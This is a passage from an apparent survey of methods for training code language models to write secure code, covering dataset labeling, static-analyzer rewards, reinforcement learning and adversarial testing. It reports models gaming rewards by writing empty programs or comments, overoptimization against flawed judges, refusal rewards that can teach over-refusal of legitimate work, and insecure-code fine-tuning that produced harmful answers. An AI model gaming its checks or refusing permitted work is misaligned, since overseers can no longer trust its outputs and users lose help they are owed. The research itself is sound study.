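They then trained SVEN again on every pair of programs that the commits had changed. This set had 15,207 pairs, about 19 times as many as the original 803, which it included. The resulting model gave weaker control over security and produced working code less often. The second run used the same settings as the first, which may have put the larger set at a disadvantage.

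Audits of vulnerability datasets have found many wrong labels. *DiverseVul* (2023) checked functions that several datasets had labeled vulnerable because a security fix changed them. Some flaws were spread over several functions. Some functions were safe and only needed a matching change, such as a new parameter. Others were unrelated to the flaw, and the commit had only changed their spacing. These unrelated functions made up 17.4 to 50 percent of the labels in four datasets. In Big-Vul, only 25 percent of the labels were right. A label counted as right only if the whole flaw lay inside the function, and training pairs built from single functions must also meet this condition. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* examined 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets and confirmed that 39 percent were vulnerable in Big-Vul, 47 percent in Devign and 65 percent in DiverseVul.

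Commit messages are also unreliable. According to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), most commits labeled as vulnerability fixes in the D2A dataset are not fixes, often because the dataset's extraction tool misinterpreted security-related words in context.

Wrong labels are especially a problem for methods such as SVEN and SafeCoder, which use masks to focus training on the changed code. If a commit labeled as a security fix only renamed a function, the loss concentrates on the new name.

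Later datasets use stricter rules. PrimeVul, introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), labels a function vulnerable if it is the only one its commit changed, if the NVD's description of the flaw names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function there. PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions. SVEN's set is the most accurate of the earlier ones, according to the same paper. *CleanVul* (2024) started from 5.4 million commits and used a language model to filter out changes unrelated to security. Vulnerability detectors trained on CleanVul scored 64.9 percent on SVEN's data, against 55.8 percent for detectors trained on PrimeVul. Both datasets were built for detection, so these scores don't show how well a model trained on either dataset would write code.

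For SafeCoder, He and colleagues replaced hand-checking with an automatic pipeline. They began with 145 million GitHub commits and kept those whose messages matched a keyword list for some weakness and which changed no more than 40 lines in two files, since large commits tend to mix a fix with other work. About 150,000 commits remained. They ran CodeQL on each project before and after the commit, and accepted the commit as a fix if all warnings for one type of weakness disappeared. The old and new versions of each function changed in an accepted commit became a pair, and GPT-4 wrote an instruction describing what both versions do, without mentioning security.

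CodeQL could process only 25,000 of the 150,000 projects, mostly because the others depended on missing libraries. It confirmed a fix in 1,211 of those it processed. Two weaknesses dominated these fixes. After rebalancing and cleaning, 465 entries remained, covering 23 weaknesses in six languages. If fixes were equally common in the projects CodeQL could not process, the pipeline missed about 6,000 of them, so the yield was small partly because of CodeQL's limits.

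The pipeline removes commits like the directory rename because they leave CodeQL's warnings unchanged. It can still label a harmless function as vulnerable if the commit changed it along with the vulnerable one. It also keeps commits that rewrite a flaw into a form CodeQL doesn't recognize.

### Mistakes drawn from the model itself

Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) argue in *PROSEC* that commit histories contain few useful fixes because programmers avoid most insecure code before they commit. Their method, ProSec, gets its insecure code from the model to be trained, which has already been through its usual training.

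1. **Write tasks that invite a weakness.** Only about 0.7 percent of the tasks in an ordinary instruction dataset lead to vulnerable code. ProSec takes a CWE and a programming language, has a general language model list situations where the weakness arises, and combines one of them with an ordinary task. In the paper's example, the ordinary task is a Java program that finds the first character in a string that does not repeat. The new task is a web application that displays this character along with the user's original text, which invites cross-site scripting. ProSec groups similar tasks and keeps one from each group.
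2. **Collect the model's mistakes.** The model answers each task several times, and a static analyzer picks out the insecure answers.
3. **Have the model repair them.** The model receives its own program along with the CWE and the analyzer's finding, and writes several repairs. ProSec keeps those with no remaining warnings. Each repair becomes the preferred answer to the original task, and the insecure program becomes the rejected one.
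4. **Add pairs for ordinary tasks.** Here the model's normal program is the preferred answer and the repaired web application is the rejected one.

The third step works because the models could often repair flaws they had failed to avoid, so the training mostly changes their preferences and teaches them little new. The fourth step keeps the model from overusing the repairs. A call such as `sanitize` may appear only in preferred programs, so a model trained on those pairs alone could start adding it everywhere, even to programs that just print text to the command line.

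Automatic repair also produces defects. When asked for a fix, the model sometimes left out part of the program and wrote that the rest would "remain unchanged". ProSec discards these answers, along with programs that don't parse and repairs that closely resemble others.

To choose among the ordinary-task pairs, Xu and colleagues first train the model on the security pairs alone and save several checkpoints. At each checkpoint they compute the average log-probability per token of the normal program and of the repaired one, each given its own task. For example, the repaired web application might rise from −0.90 to −0.70 to −0.55 over three checkpoints while the normal command-line program falls from −0.50 to −0.58 to −0.70. In that case, the security training is apparently making the model less likely to write the normal program. ProSec ranks the pairs by how consistently the two values move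 in opposite directions, measured by Kendall rank correlation, and keeps the highest-ranking ones.

The new tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary ones, and the final dataset was seven times the size of SafeCoder's. In the June 2025 version, training with SimPO as the preference loss reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 50.6 to 33.5 percent for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0 to 26.0 percent for CodeLlama-7B. Scores on ordinary programming stayed level or rose, apart from a slight drop for Phi-4-mini, but they collapsed when the training data had too few ordinary-task pairs.

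Two later papers disagree about that last result. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) found that ProSec and SafeCoder both improved security at what it calls a "prohibitive cost to functionality". *PurpCode* (2025) found that ProSec improved security with no loss of utility. Both papers compare ProSec with a method of their own, so neither is a neutral test.

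### Pairs written by a stronger model

The third source is DiSCo, the Python dataset that *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* used for Localized Preference Optimization (LPO). GPT-4o wrote all of it. Simply asking for an insecure program and a secure version tends to produce easy examples of common weaknesses, so the researchers supplied the topics. They took 534 security issues from MITRE's CWE website and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and listed 75 Python libraries that programmers often use insecurely. Each prompt combined entries from these lists, and GPT-4o returned a task, an insecure program, a secure one and an explanation of each.

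The resulting dataset has 9,987 pairs across 431 CWE categories, compared with nine categories in SVEN's. It averages only about 23 pairs per category, while SVEN's averages 89.

GPT-4o's mistakes differ from those in commits. Sometimes the explanation did not match the code, the program did not match the task, or the two versions did different things, which can teach a model trained on the pair to drop a feature. CodeQL or Bandit flagged 37.4 percent of the supposedly secure programs. The researchers gave the warnings to GPT-4o and asked it to revise its secure programs, which lowered the share to 12.7 percent. They also trained StarCoder2 with LPO on several versions of the data.

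| Training data | "Secure" programs still flagged | Insecure output, SecurityEval | pass@1, HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, flagged pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

All of the improvement came from the first revision. Removing the pairs that were still flagged did not help, possibly because some of them were sound examples. A warning may refer to a second flaw that is in both versions, and what the two versions share does not affect LPO's preference term. Further revisions made the code needlessly elaborate, and the model trained on it solved fewer ordinary problems.

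CodeQL and Bandit also scored the trained models, so part of the drop from 30.7 to 11.4 percent may come from code that passes the two tools' checks more often but is no harder to attack.

### When the "secure" program is not secure

An analyzer used to filter training pairs passes its blind spots on to the model. Suppose a model writes ten repairs for a flagged program. Four remove the flaw, two only rewrite it in a form that the analyzer misses, and four still trigger the warning. A pipeline that keeps every repair without a warning keeps six, two of which are still insecure. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce the disguised flaw as well as the real fix, and an evaluation that uses the same analyzer counts both as improvements.

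In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 generated programs by hand and judged 61 percent secure, while CodeQL classed 80 percent as secure. So at least 19 of every 80 programs that CodeQL approved, almost a quarter, were insecure. Semgrep, another analyzer, classed 60 percent as secure, but only 65 percent of its reports matched the human judgment. Its total was close to the human one because its missed flaws and false alarms largely canceled out.

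Static analyzers look less reliable when their results are checked against exploit tests. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) ran Semgrep on applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had written for BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks the generated programs. Semgrep flagged only 32.4 percent of the applications that were successfully exploited. On RiskyPy, analyzers flagged 80 to 94 percent of the insecure programs, but its tasks were chosen because analyzers flag their solutions. A flagged program may also have flaws that the tool doesn't report, so removing the flagged pattern does not necessarily make it safe.

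Analyzers are more accurate on narrow tasks when they have rules written for those tasks. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them specific to its test scenarios, and checked the results by hand on 40 programs. CodeQL was wrong on three, missing flaws in two and raising a false alarm on one. The sample is small, but it suggests that CodeQL is more reliable for checking SVEN's short completions than for filtering thousands of programs on open-ended tasks.

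SafeCoder's pipeline cannot collect a pair for a weakness that CodeQL has no query for, however often programmers fix it, so some weaknesses may never enter the training data. When Morkonda and colleagues used CodeQL to look for MITRE's top 25 weaknesses in generated code, it found no instances of six of them, and it had no query for three of those six.

Human fixes can fail as well. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) presents a dataset of vulnerable functions with a separate label for repaired functions that needed another patch for a later CVE. The dataset also marks "fixes" that change only comments. It keeps commits that mix several changes and assigns each label a level of confidence. A function gets high confidence if it is the only one changed or if the CVE description names it, and low confidence if its file has several changed functions and only the commit message names it. Developers of code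 models could use these levels to decide which pairs to train on.

SVEN's training set is the only one of the four in which people checked each label individually. SVEN used CodeQL to score the trained model but not to select the training pairs, so its measured gain is less circular than those of the other three.

### The model's own pairs or another model's

Xu and colleagues took both programs in each pair from the model being trained, to disturb its ordinary behavior as little as possible. Another reason to do this is that lowering the probability of a vulnerable program changes little if the model would hardly ever have written it. ProSec's rejected programs are mistakes the model actually made, while DiSCo's are mistakes GPT-4o wrote on request, and a smaller model may make different mistakes.

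The published comparisons don't isolate this factor. Xu and colleagues report that ProSec's data made models 25.2 to 35.4 percent more secure than SafeCoder's did, but they were comparing a model's own pairs with human fixes. They used equal amounts of data, which controls for size but not for the different tasks and labels.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* compared DiSCo, a dataset from a stronger model, with SafeCoder's human fixes. On SecurityEval, about half of the output of four SafeCoder models was insecure, compared with 27 to 32 percent for models after supervised training on DiSCo. On LLMSecEval, three of the four SafeCoder models did worse than the same models without that training. SafeCoder's training covered only 25 weaknesses, while the tests counted every warning, so DiSCo's broader coverage may explain much of the difference. DiSCo also used the same analyzers as the tests,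 which may explain some of the rest.

An indirect comparison suggests that pairs built from a model's own mistakes work better than pairs made by inserting vulnerabilities into correct programs. Yin and colleagues used inserted vulnerabilities, and DPO on those pairs raised the security rate by an average of only 1.7 points. ProSec used the model's own mistakes, and SimPO on those pairs produced gains of 17 points on one model and 26 on another. But the two studies also used different models, losses and amounts of data, and ProSec's models started out less secure, so they had more room to improve.

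The source of the code can also affect behavior unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment on this that used ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, not preference pairs.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using requests that presented the code as educational material. When Claude had written the code, the trained model gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful answers 25.2 percent of the time. Such answers almost disappeared when GPT-4.1 had written the code itself. Without the educational framing, code from either model caused broad harm, so training a model on its own code is not always safe.

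Using the model's own output has practical drawbacks too. ProSec's pairs have to be generated again for each new model, whereas the same DiSCo pairs were used for four models. ProSec also produces no pair when the model cannot repair its mistake. Models often fail to repair flaws such as missing path checks, so a programmer or a stronger model has to write the secure version.

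## Reinforcement learning from human and automatic judgments of security

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the programs the model writes, whereas training on pairs requires a secure program, already written by a person or a model, for each pair. The scores can come from a person, a static analyzer, a second model or an attack on the running program. The trained model also learns from scoring errors, so most of the research is about improving the scoring.

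### What human raters can see

RLHF starts with people who compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, to predict these choices. Its loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores of the preferred and rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RM}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

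Finally, developers train the policy on the objective from which DPO is derived, the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

If the reward model gives the repaired `html_content` a score of 1.2 and the original 0.4, it predicts that a rater will choose the repaired version 69 percent of the time. With enough comparisons, the gap between the scores approaches the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the repaired version, which is 2.2 when nine in ten choose it. If raters can't see the difference and guess, the gap is zero and the reward carries no information about security.

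A bias that raters share does more damage than random guessing. Suppose raters find the vulnerable function tidier because it is shorter, and choose the repaired one only 45 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a reward fitted to these choices would cut the probability of the repaired version relative to the vulnerable one by a factor of about seven.

There is only indirect evidence on how well people notice vulnerabilities in generated code. Morkonda and colleagues summarize two experiments with conflicting results. In one, developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, and developers trusted the security of AI-generated code more than the security of their own. The other found no significant difference, but its tasks involved only low-level operations in C. Neither result measures how often raters spot flaws, though misplaced trust would make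 someone a less reliable rater.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, are more optimistic about experts, who they say can identify a flaw after reading 40 to 60 percent of a program. But as they describe it, they based this claim on how far into each program the labeled vulnerable code extends, without testing human readers. Raters who see only one function also lack the surrounding code, which an earlier audit found necessary for judging every confirmed vulnerability it examined.

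Some popular tools use human security ratings, but Morkonda and colleagues give no details about the raters or the effect on the code. REAL, SecCoderX, PurpCode and FALCON, the main methods below, all use software as the judge. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) also did this, to reduce ordinary coding errors. It ran a compiler's static analysis after every token because most real code has no extensive unit tests.

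### Four programs and one update

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward, and then gives each program credit for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no second network. It compares several programs written for the same prompt, and *PurpCode* gives the formula for the advantage of program *i* out of *n*:

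$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Every token in a program receives that program's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how much a single step can change their probabilities.

Suppose a model writes four programs that should display a visitor's comment. One reward function adds 0.6 for working code and 0.4 for secure code. Another multiplies the two judgments, so a program must pass both to receive any reward.

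| Program | Added reward | Advantage | Multiplied reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the comment, escaped | 1.0 | +1.39 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Displays the comment, unescaped | 0.6 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Returns an empty page | 0.4 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Garbles the comment, unescaped | 0 | −1.39 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the added reward, the update makes the working but vulnerable program more likely, because it scores above the group's average. The empty page becomes less likely here only because the group contains better programs. On a harder task, the model might write three garbled, unescaped pages and one empty one. The empty page then has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect program's under the multiplied reward. Its advantage is this high despite a reward of only 0.4 because the calculation divides by the group's standard deviation.

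The multiplied reward gives all four of those programs zero, which avoids rewarding empty code but leaves the model nothing to learn from.

GRPO gets no signal from a prompt when all the programs sampled for it receive the same reward, whether they all passed or all failed. PurpCode compensates by drawing more prompts. If the target is 64 useful prompts and only 40 percent of the previous batch had mixed rewards, it draws 160.

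### A security score that never changed

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) ran a small pilot with the 0.6 and 0.4 weights. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with PPO on competitive programming problems in Python and took the security score from the analyzer Bandit. They gave 20 prompts to each of four versions of the model, one with supervised training only and three with PPO. Bandit found no security issues in any of the 80 programs, so the security score was always 1.0.

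Adding 0.4 to every reward also raises the average by 0.4, so it changes no program's advantage. Three of the four versions passed no tests but still had an average reward of 0.40. A developer who watched only the combined reward might mistake this for partial success.

The pilot's main idea was to give partial credit for functionality. A program earned 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without errors and 0.6 for printing something, and the rest depended on tests. The best of the three PPO versions raised the share of valid programs from 45 to 60 percent, while the other two lowered it to 15 and 25 percent. The best version passed at least one test on only one prompt. The reported averages apparently leave out the partial credit, since valid syntax alone would have raised the supervised version's average to at least 0.45.

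Programs that read a few numbers and print a result contain little that an attacker could exploit. In a separate benchmark, Sijwali and Saha found that 99.7 percent of StarCoder2-7B's programs were clean on security, the highest share of any model, but only 20 percent had valid syntax. For DeepSeek-6.7B, 96 percent were clean and 83 percent had valid syntax. A model can learn from a security reward only if the prompts sometimes lead it to write vulnerable code. The reward must also distinguish secure code from code that does nothing.

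### Unit tests and a static analyzer

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, found that a model rewarded only for clean analyzer results learned to exploit the reward by writing empty programs and comments. Their method, REAL, therefore averages two scores. The first is the share of unit tests that a program passes. The second is 1 if their own static analyzer finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1.

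The analyzer traces how data moves through a program. For SQL injection, it looks for a path from user input to a database call with no safeguard along the way. Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, even if that meant more false alarms than tools such as CodeQL produce.

Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained using PPO. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks and covers 17 weaknesses. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks and covers only SQL injection. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

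| Training | SecCodePLT+: works | Passes analyzer | Both | SafeSQL: works | Passes analyzer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Supervised | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| Unit tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyzer only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| REAL | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

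Training only for working code cut the share of SafeSQL solutions that passed the analyzer from 88 to 6 percent. A query built by joining strings returns the right rows for harmless inputs, so the unit tests did not penalize it. Combining the unit-test and analyzer scores worked much better than using either alone. Supervised training was a strong baseline, and for the smallest model it scored 45.7 percent on SecCodePLT+, compared with 39.6 percent for REAL.

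The same analyzer supplied the reward and judged security in this table, so the security results are partly circular, as DiSCo's were. Yao and colleagues also tried basing the reward on security unit tests instead of the analyzer. For the 7B model, the share of programs passing both checks fell from 61.6 to 31.7 percent, but this comparison is also partly circular because the analyzer again judged security. The choice of security judge cannot explain why the share of working programs also fell, from 75.6 to 63.4 percent.

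### Learned judges

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, which introduces SecCoderX, argues that static analyzers are unsuitable for this kind of training because they cover a fixed set of weaknesses, often need code that compiles, and are too slow to check thousands of programs per training step. PurpCode solved the speed problem, at least for Python. Most of the delay was the analyzer's start-up time, so PurpCode packed many programs into one request and checked thousands in less than a minute.

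SecCoderX uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of an analyzer. Its developers took vulnerable functions from detection datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe projects in which similar code might occur. They turned these into 24,000 coding tasks, each designed to elicit code with a particular CWE. During training, the reward model receives the program and that CWE number, so it checks only for that weakness.

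Giving the reward model the CWE raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, from 64.0 to 67.9 across four detection benchmarks. The model caught 81 percent of vulnerable programs, but only 59 percent of the programs it flagged were vulnerable, so using it as a reward would often penalize secure code.

SecCoderX runs no unit tests during training. It protects function by comparing each program with the one the untrained model wrote for the same prompt. The full reward is

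$$r=r_{fmt}+r_{vul}+r_{len}+r_{vul}\,r_{len}\,(1+r_{ast})$$

Here *r*<sub>fmt</sub> is 1 for correct formatting, *r*<sub>vul</sub> is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and *r*<sub>ast</sub> measures structural similarity to the original program from 0 to 1. The length score *r*<sub>len</sub> is 1 if the program is between 30 percent shorter and 50 percent longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 percent shorter, and −2 otherwise.

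A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 7.6. A vulnerable program of normal length gets 2 and an empty one gets −3, so the multiplied term removes the incentive to write nothing. But a secure program that is 40 percent shorter than the original and has a similarity of 0.5 gets only 1, less than the vulnerable program. Some good fixes shorten code, such as replacing hand-written file handling with one safe library call.

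The developers trained three models with GRPO and compared them with SafeCoder and ProSec. They scored each program by the share of its functionality that works, and gave insecure programs zero. The first four columns show average scores across the CyberSecEval and CWEval benchmarks. The last two show scores on CWEval alone, which uses exploit tests to check security.

| Model | Untrained | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX | CWEval, untrained | CWEval, SecCoderX |
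|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% | 32.9% | 34.3% |

SecCoderX was the only method that improved on the untrained models, but its average gain was just 3 percentage points, and about 1.5 on CWEval. For the 7B Qwen model, removing the vulnerability reward erased most of the gain. Removing the similarity score reduced working code by 5.6 points but raised security enough to increase the combined measure slightly, so the similarity score may be unnecessary.

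Both the analyzer in REAL and the reward model in SecCoderX score a finished program, so GRPO gives the same credit to the vulnerable line and to the harmless ones around it. A process reward model scores code while the code model is still writing it. SecCodePRM splits a program into steps at blank lines and scores each step as the probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable. Yu and colleagues took most of the labels from differences between vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. A step that the fix changed counts as vulnerable, and so do functions that call the changed code.

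SecCodePRM scores a whole program by averaging the scores of its steps, with more weight on the riskiest ones. For example, steps scoring 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6 have a plain average of 0.37. With a temperature of 0.5 in the weighting formula, the worst step gets 90 percent of the weight and the program scores −0.46.

Yu and colleagues report that SecCodePRM classified both functions correctly in 93.7 percent of PrimeVul pairs, compared with 12.9 percent for GPT-4. On PreciseBugs, another dataset, it had an F1 score of only 0.59 for whole programs but a perfect score for partial ones. Because partial programs contain less information, the perfect score suggests that something other than the flaw may reveal the labels. Yu and colleagues guarded against one such shortcut by excluding data in which vulnerable functions were up to three times as long as secure ones.

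In one experiment, the judge SecCodePRM chose among 10 or 20 candidate programs, and the model that wrote them was left unchanged. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked and the share that were both working and secure each rose by more than 10 percent. Training a model against a judge tests it far more severely than choosing once from 20 candidates, because a model in training can adapt to the judge's errors.

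### Refusing a request and writing it safely

A coding assistant should refuse requests for malware and write secure code when an ordinary request is easy to implement insecurely. PurpCode trains for both, so its results combine two different skills.

Training begins by giving the model guidelines on what to refuse and coding hints for the prompt at hand, which it reasons about before it answers. For a program that loads a YAML file, the model should mention improper input validation (CWE-20) in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. The developers then fine-tune the model only on answers that pass automatic checks. They adapted this approach from OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a general safety framework in which a model learns written specifications and then practices applying them through reinforcement learning.

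In PurpCode's second stage, GRPO rewards secure code with 1 and insecure code with 0. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because the developers consider refusing better than writing vulnerable code. Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer judges whether code is secure, and a language model judges whether an answer assists an attack.

Giving refusals a reward of 0.8 can also train the model to refuse legitimate work. If it answers an ordinary request with one refusal and three insecure programs, the refusal's advantage is +1.73, so the model becomes more likely to refuse. If one of the three programs were secure, the refusal would still have an advantage of +0.77, against +1.21 for the secure program. PurpCode counters this by including other prompts, for which it rewards working code and helpful answers to basic security questions.

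In one competition's attack tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, learning the rules doubled what its developers call cyber safety, and reinforcement learning raised it by a further 20%. The term covers both refusals and secure code, so these figures do not measure how much more secure the model's code became.

### When the reward rises and security falls

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested whether a rising security reward means safer code. Their own method, FALCON, judges a program by what happens when somebody attacks it:

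1. A language model writes probes, which are short scripts that call the program with hostile input. For `html_content`, a probe could submit a comment that contains a script. The probe does not specify what the right output would be.
2. FALCON discards probes that replace the function under attack or carry out the harmful action themselves. In one set of experiments it discarded 11 percent of 24,515 probes.
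3. The remaining probes run in a sandbox, and FALCON records return values, errors, logs and attempted commands.
4. A verifier looks for crashes and applies 21 fixed rules to this record. The rule for cross-site scripting applies if the script comes back as something a browser would execute.

For reinforcement learning, the security reward is 0 if the verifier finds a violation and 1 otherwise, even when no probe reached the code. Some vulnerable programs therefore receive a reward of 1, but secure programs rarely receive a 0. Qwen3-8B generated the probes once, using the untrained models' solutions as input, and these probes were reused for the whole run to save time.

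Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B with GRPO on the 655 tasks in SecCodePLT+. Half the reward came from unit tests and half from a security judge. The researchers compared three judges alone and in pairs, averaging the two scores in each pair, and ran every configuration with three random seeds. The results below are secure-pass@1 on the 164 held-out tasks, measured with functional and security tests that were not used in any reward.

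| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |

The training reward rose steadily in all six configurations. For the 3B model trained with REAL's analyzer or SecCodePRM alone, secure-pass@1 eventually fell even as the reward kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, meaning that the model gets better at earning the reward but worse at the task the reward is meant to measure. Each run produced about 262,000 programs, which gave the model many chances to find code that its judge wrongly approved.

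Some of that code may have contained disguised flaws, like those an analyzer misses when it filters training pairs. However, we can't tell from the joint score whether the 3B model's programs stayed vulnerable or stopped working. Le and colleagues also used SecCodePRM to produce one score per program, so its poor result doesn't show whether step-by-step credit works.

Combining two judges that only read the code did not help, but adding FALCON to either one did, and the combinations also beat FALCON alone. One likely reason is that observed attacks expose errors that the code-reading judges miss, while those judges penalize some flaws that the fixed probes do not reach. The models trained with FALCON also stayed closer to their original behavior, as measured by KL divergence.

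Part of FALCON's advantage may come from running attacks on the program, as the final tests do. The training and test tasks also came from the same dataset, so the experiment does not show how FALCON would work on unfamiliar weaknesses. Some of the differences are small. For the 7B model, for example, adding REAL's analyzer to FALCON improved the result by 2.2 points, or fewer than four tasks.

A separate test supports judging programs by their behavior rather than by their source code. Le and colleagues ran CWEval's attacks on generated programs and measured how often several judges correctly determined whether each program had failed. FALCON's crash check and fixed rules were right 97.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 88 percent of the time when it read the record of the attack, but only 61 percent when it read the source code. CodeQL was right 57 percent of the time. This test was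 easier for FALCON than training, because CWEval supplied attacks known to work, whereas FALCON normally has to find its own.

A reward can be misleading even without updates to the model's weights. In another experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval and revised them over five rounds using feedback from one of four judges. The table compares how much each judge's verdicts improved with how much secure-pass@1 improved on the benchmark's hidden tests.

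| Feedback | Gain according to the judge | Gain in secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Language model writing tests with expected outputs | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The gain measured with CodeQL was real here, though small. A model has much less opportunity to exploit an analyzer in five revisions than in 50 passes through a training set. The language model reviewing the code approved many more programs by the fifth round, but those programs were no more secure on balance.

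FALCON helped less when coding agents had to edit whole projects. On 186 Python tasks from the SusVibes benchmark, it raised the share of GPT-5.4's patches that passed the security criteria from 20 to 25 percent, averaged over three agent systems. Its probes can find only the flaws they trigger, and most patches that passed them still failed the benchmark's security tests.

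## Adversarial training

Reinforcement learning improves a model's answers to the prompts its developer chose, but the model can still fail badly on other prompts. Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause these failures and trains the model to answer them securely.

### A minimum over a maximum

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, state the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\subseteq\Delta(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

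Here *x* is an input, *y* the right answer, *f*<sub>θ</sub> the model with weights θ, and ℓ the loss. Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed changes to *x*. The maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause, and training adjusts θ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over all inputs.

For secure code, the loss could be the chance that the model writes a vulnerable program. Suppose a model fails to escape a visitor's comment in 10 percent of its answers to a plainly worded request, 20 percent when the wording is informal, and 90 percent when the variables have unusual names. One training run would change these rates to 0, 0 and 75 percent, and another would change all three to 30 percent. If the three versions are equally common, ordinary training favors the first result because its average failure rate is lower, at 25 percent. Adversarial training favors the second because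 its highest failure rate is 30 percent rather than 75. However, the model then fails more often on the plain request than it did before training.

The result depends on which code changes are allowed. Bielik and Vechev trained models to predict types, such as whether a variable holds a number or text. In their example, renaming `hex` to `color` is allowed because it leaves every type unchanged, but the model then gets two types wrong.

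*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes to a prompt that leave the correct code the same from changes that require different code. Replacing a word in a comment with a synonym leaves the original program correct, but if the variable `i` is renamed `b` in the opening lines, the rest of the program has to use `b` too.

Security also requires that the changed request still need the same protection. Renaming `content` in `html_content` would be allowed, but adding a comment that the caller has already escaped the text would not, because escaping it again would then be a mistake.

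Nobody can try every allowed change, so developers approximate the maximum by searching. This search is harder for code than for images. Bielik and Vechev point out that changing one word can disturb a model more than slightly changing a pixel, and that a change anywhere in a program can mislead a model that reads all of it. Adversarial training alone made their models 0 to 7 percent more robust, depending on the architecture. The gain reached 15 percent when they also let the model decline to answer and removed parts of the program that did not matter for the prediction.

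### Testing without training

Adversarial testing searches for failures but does not change the model's weights. He and Vechev used SVEN's vulnerable prefix for testing, though it is sometimes cited as adversarial training. They trained it on pairs chosen in advance and never searched for prompts that defeated the secure prefix to use as training data. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, add that the SVEN paper does not define what an attacker can do, so it is unclear what the test would protect against.

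Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN and SafeCoder by having GPT-4o rewrite the comments in unfinished programs without changing the programming task. Some rewrites turned the comments into informal questions, some removed most of them, and some reversed any security advice in them. The researchers then used CodeQL to evaluate the completed programs.

| Change to the comments | SVEN, CodeGen-2B | SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B |
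|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% secure | 89.0% secure |
| Security advice reversed | −13.1 points | −8.4 points |
| Informal questions | −9 points | −2.7 points |
| One short question left | −2 points | −2.6 points |

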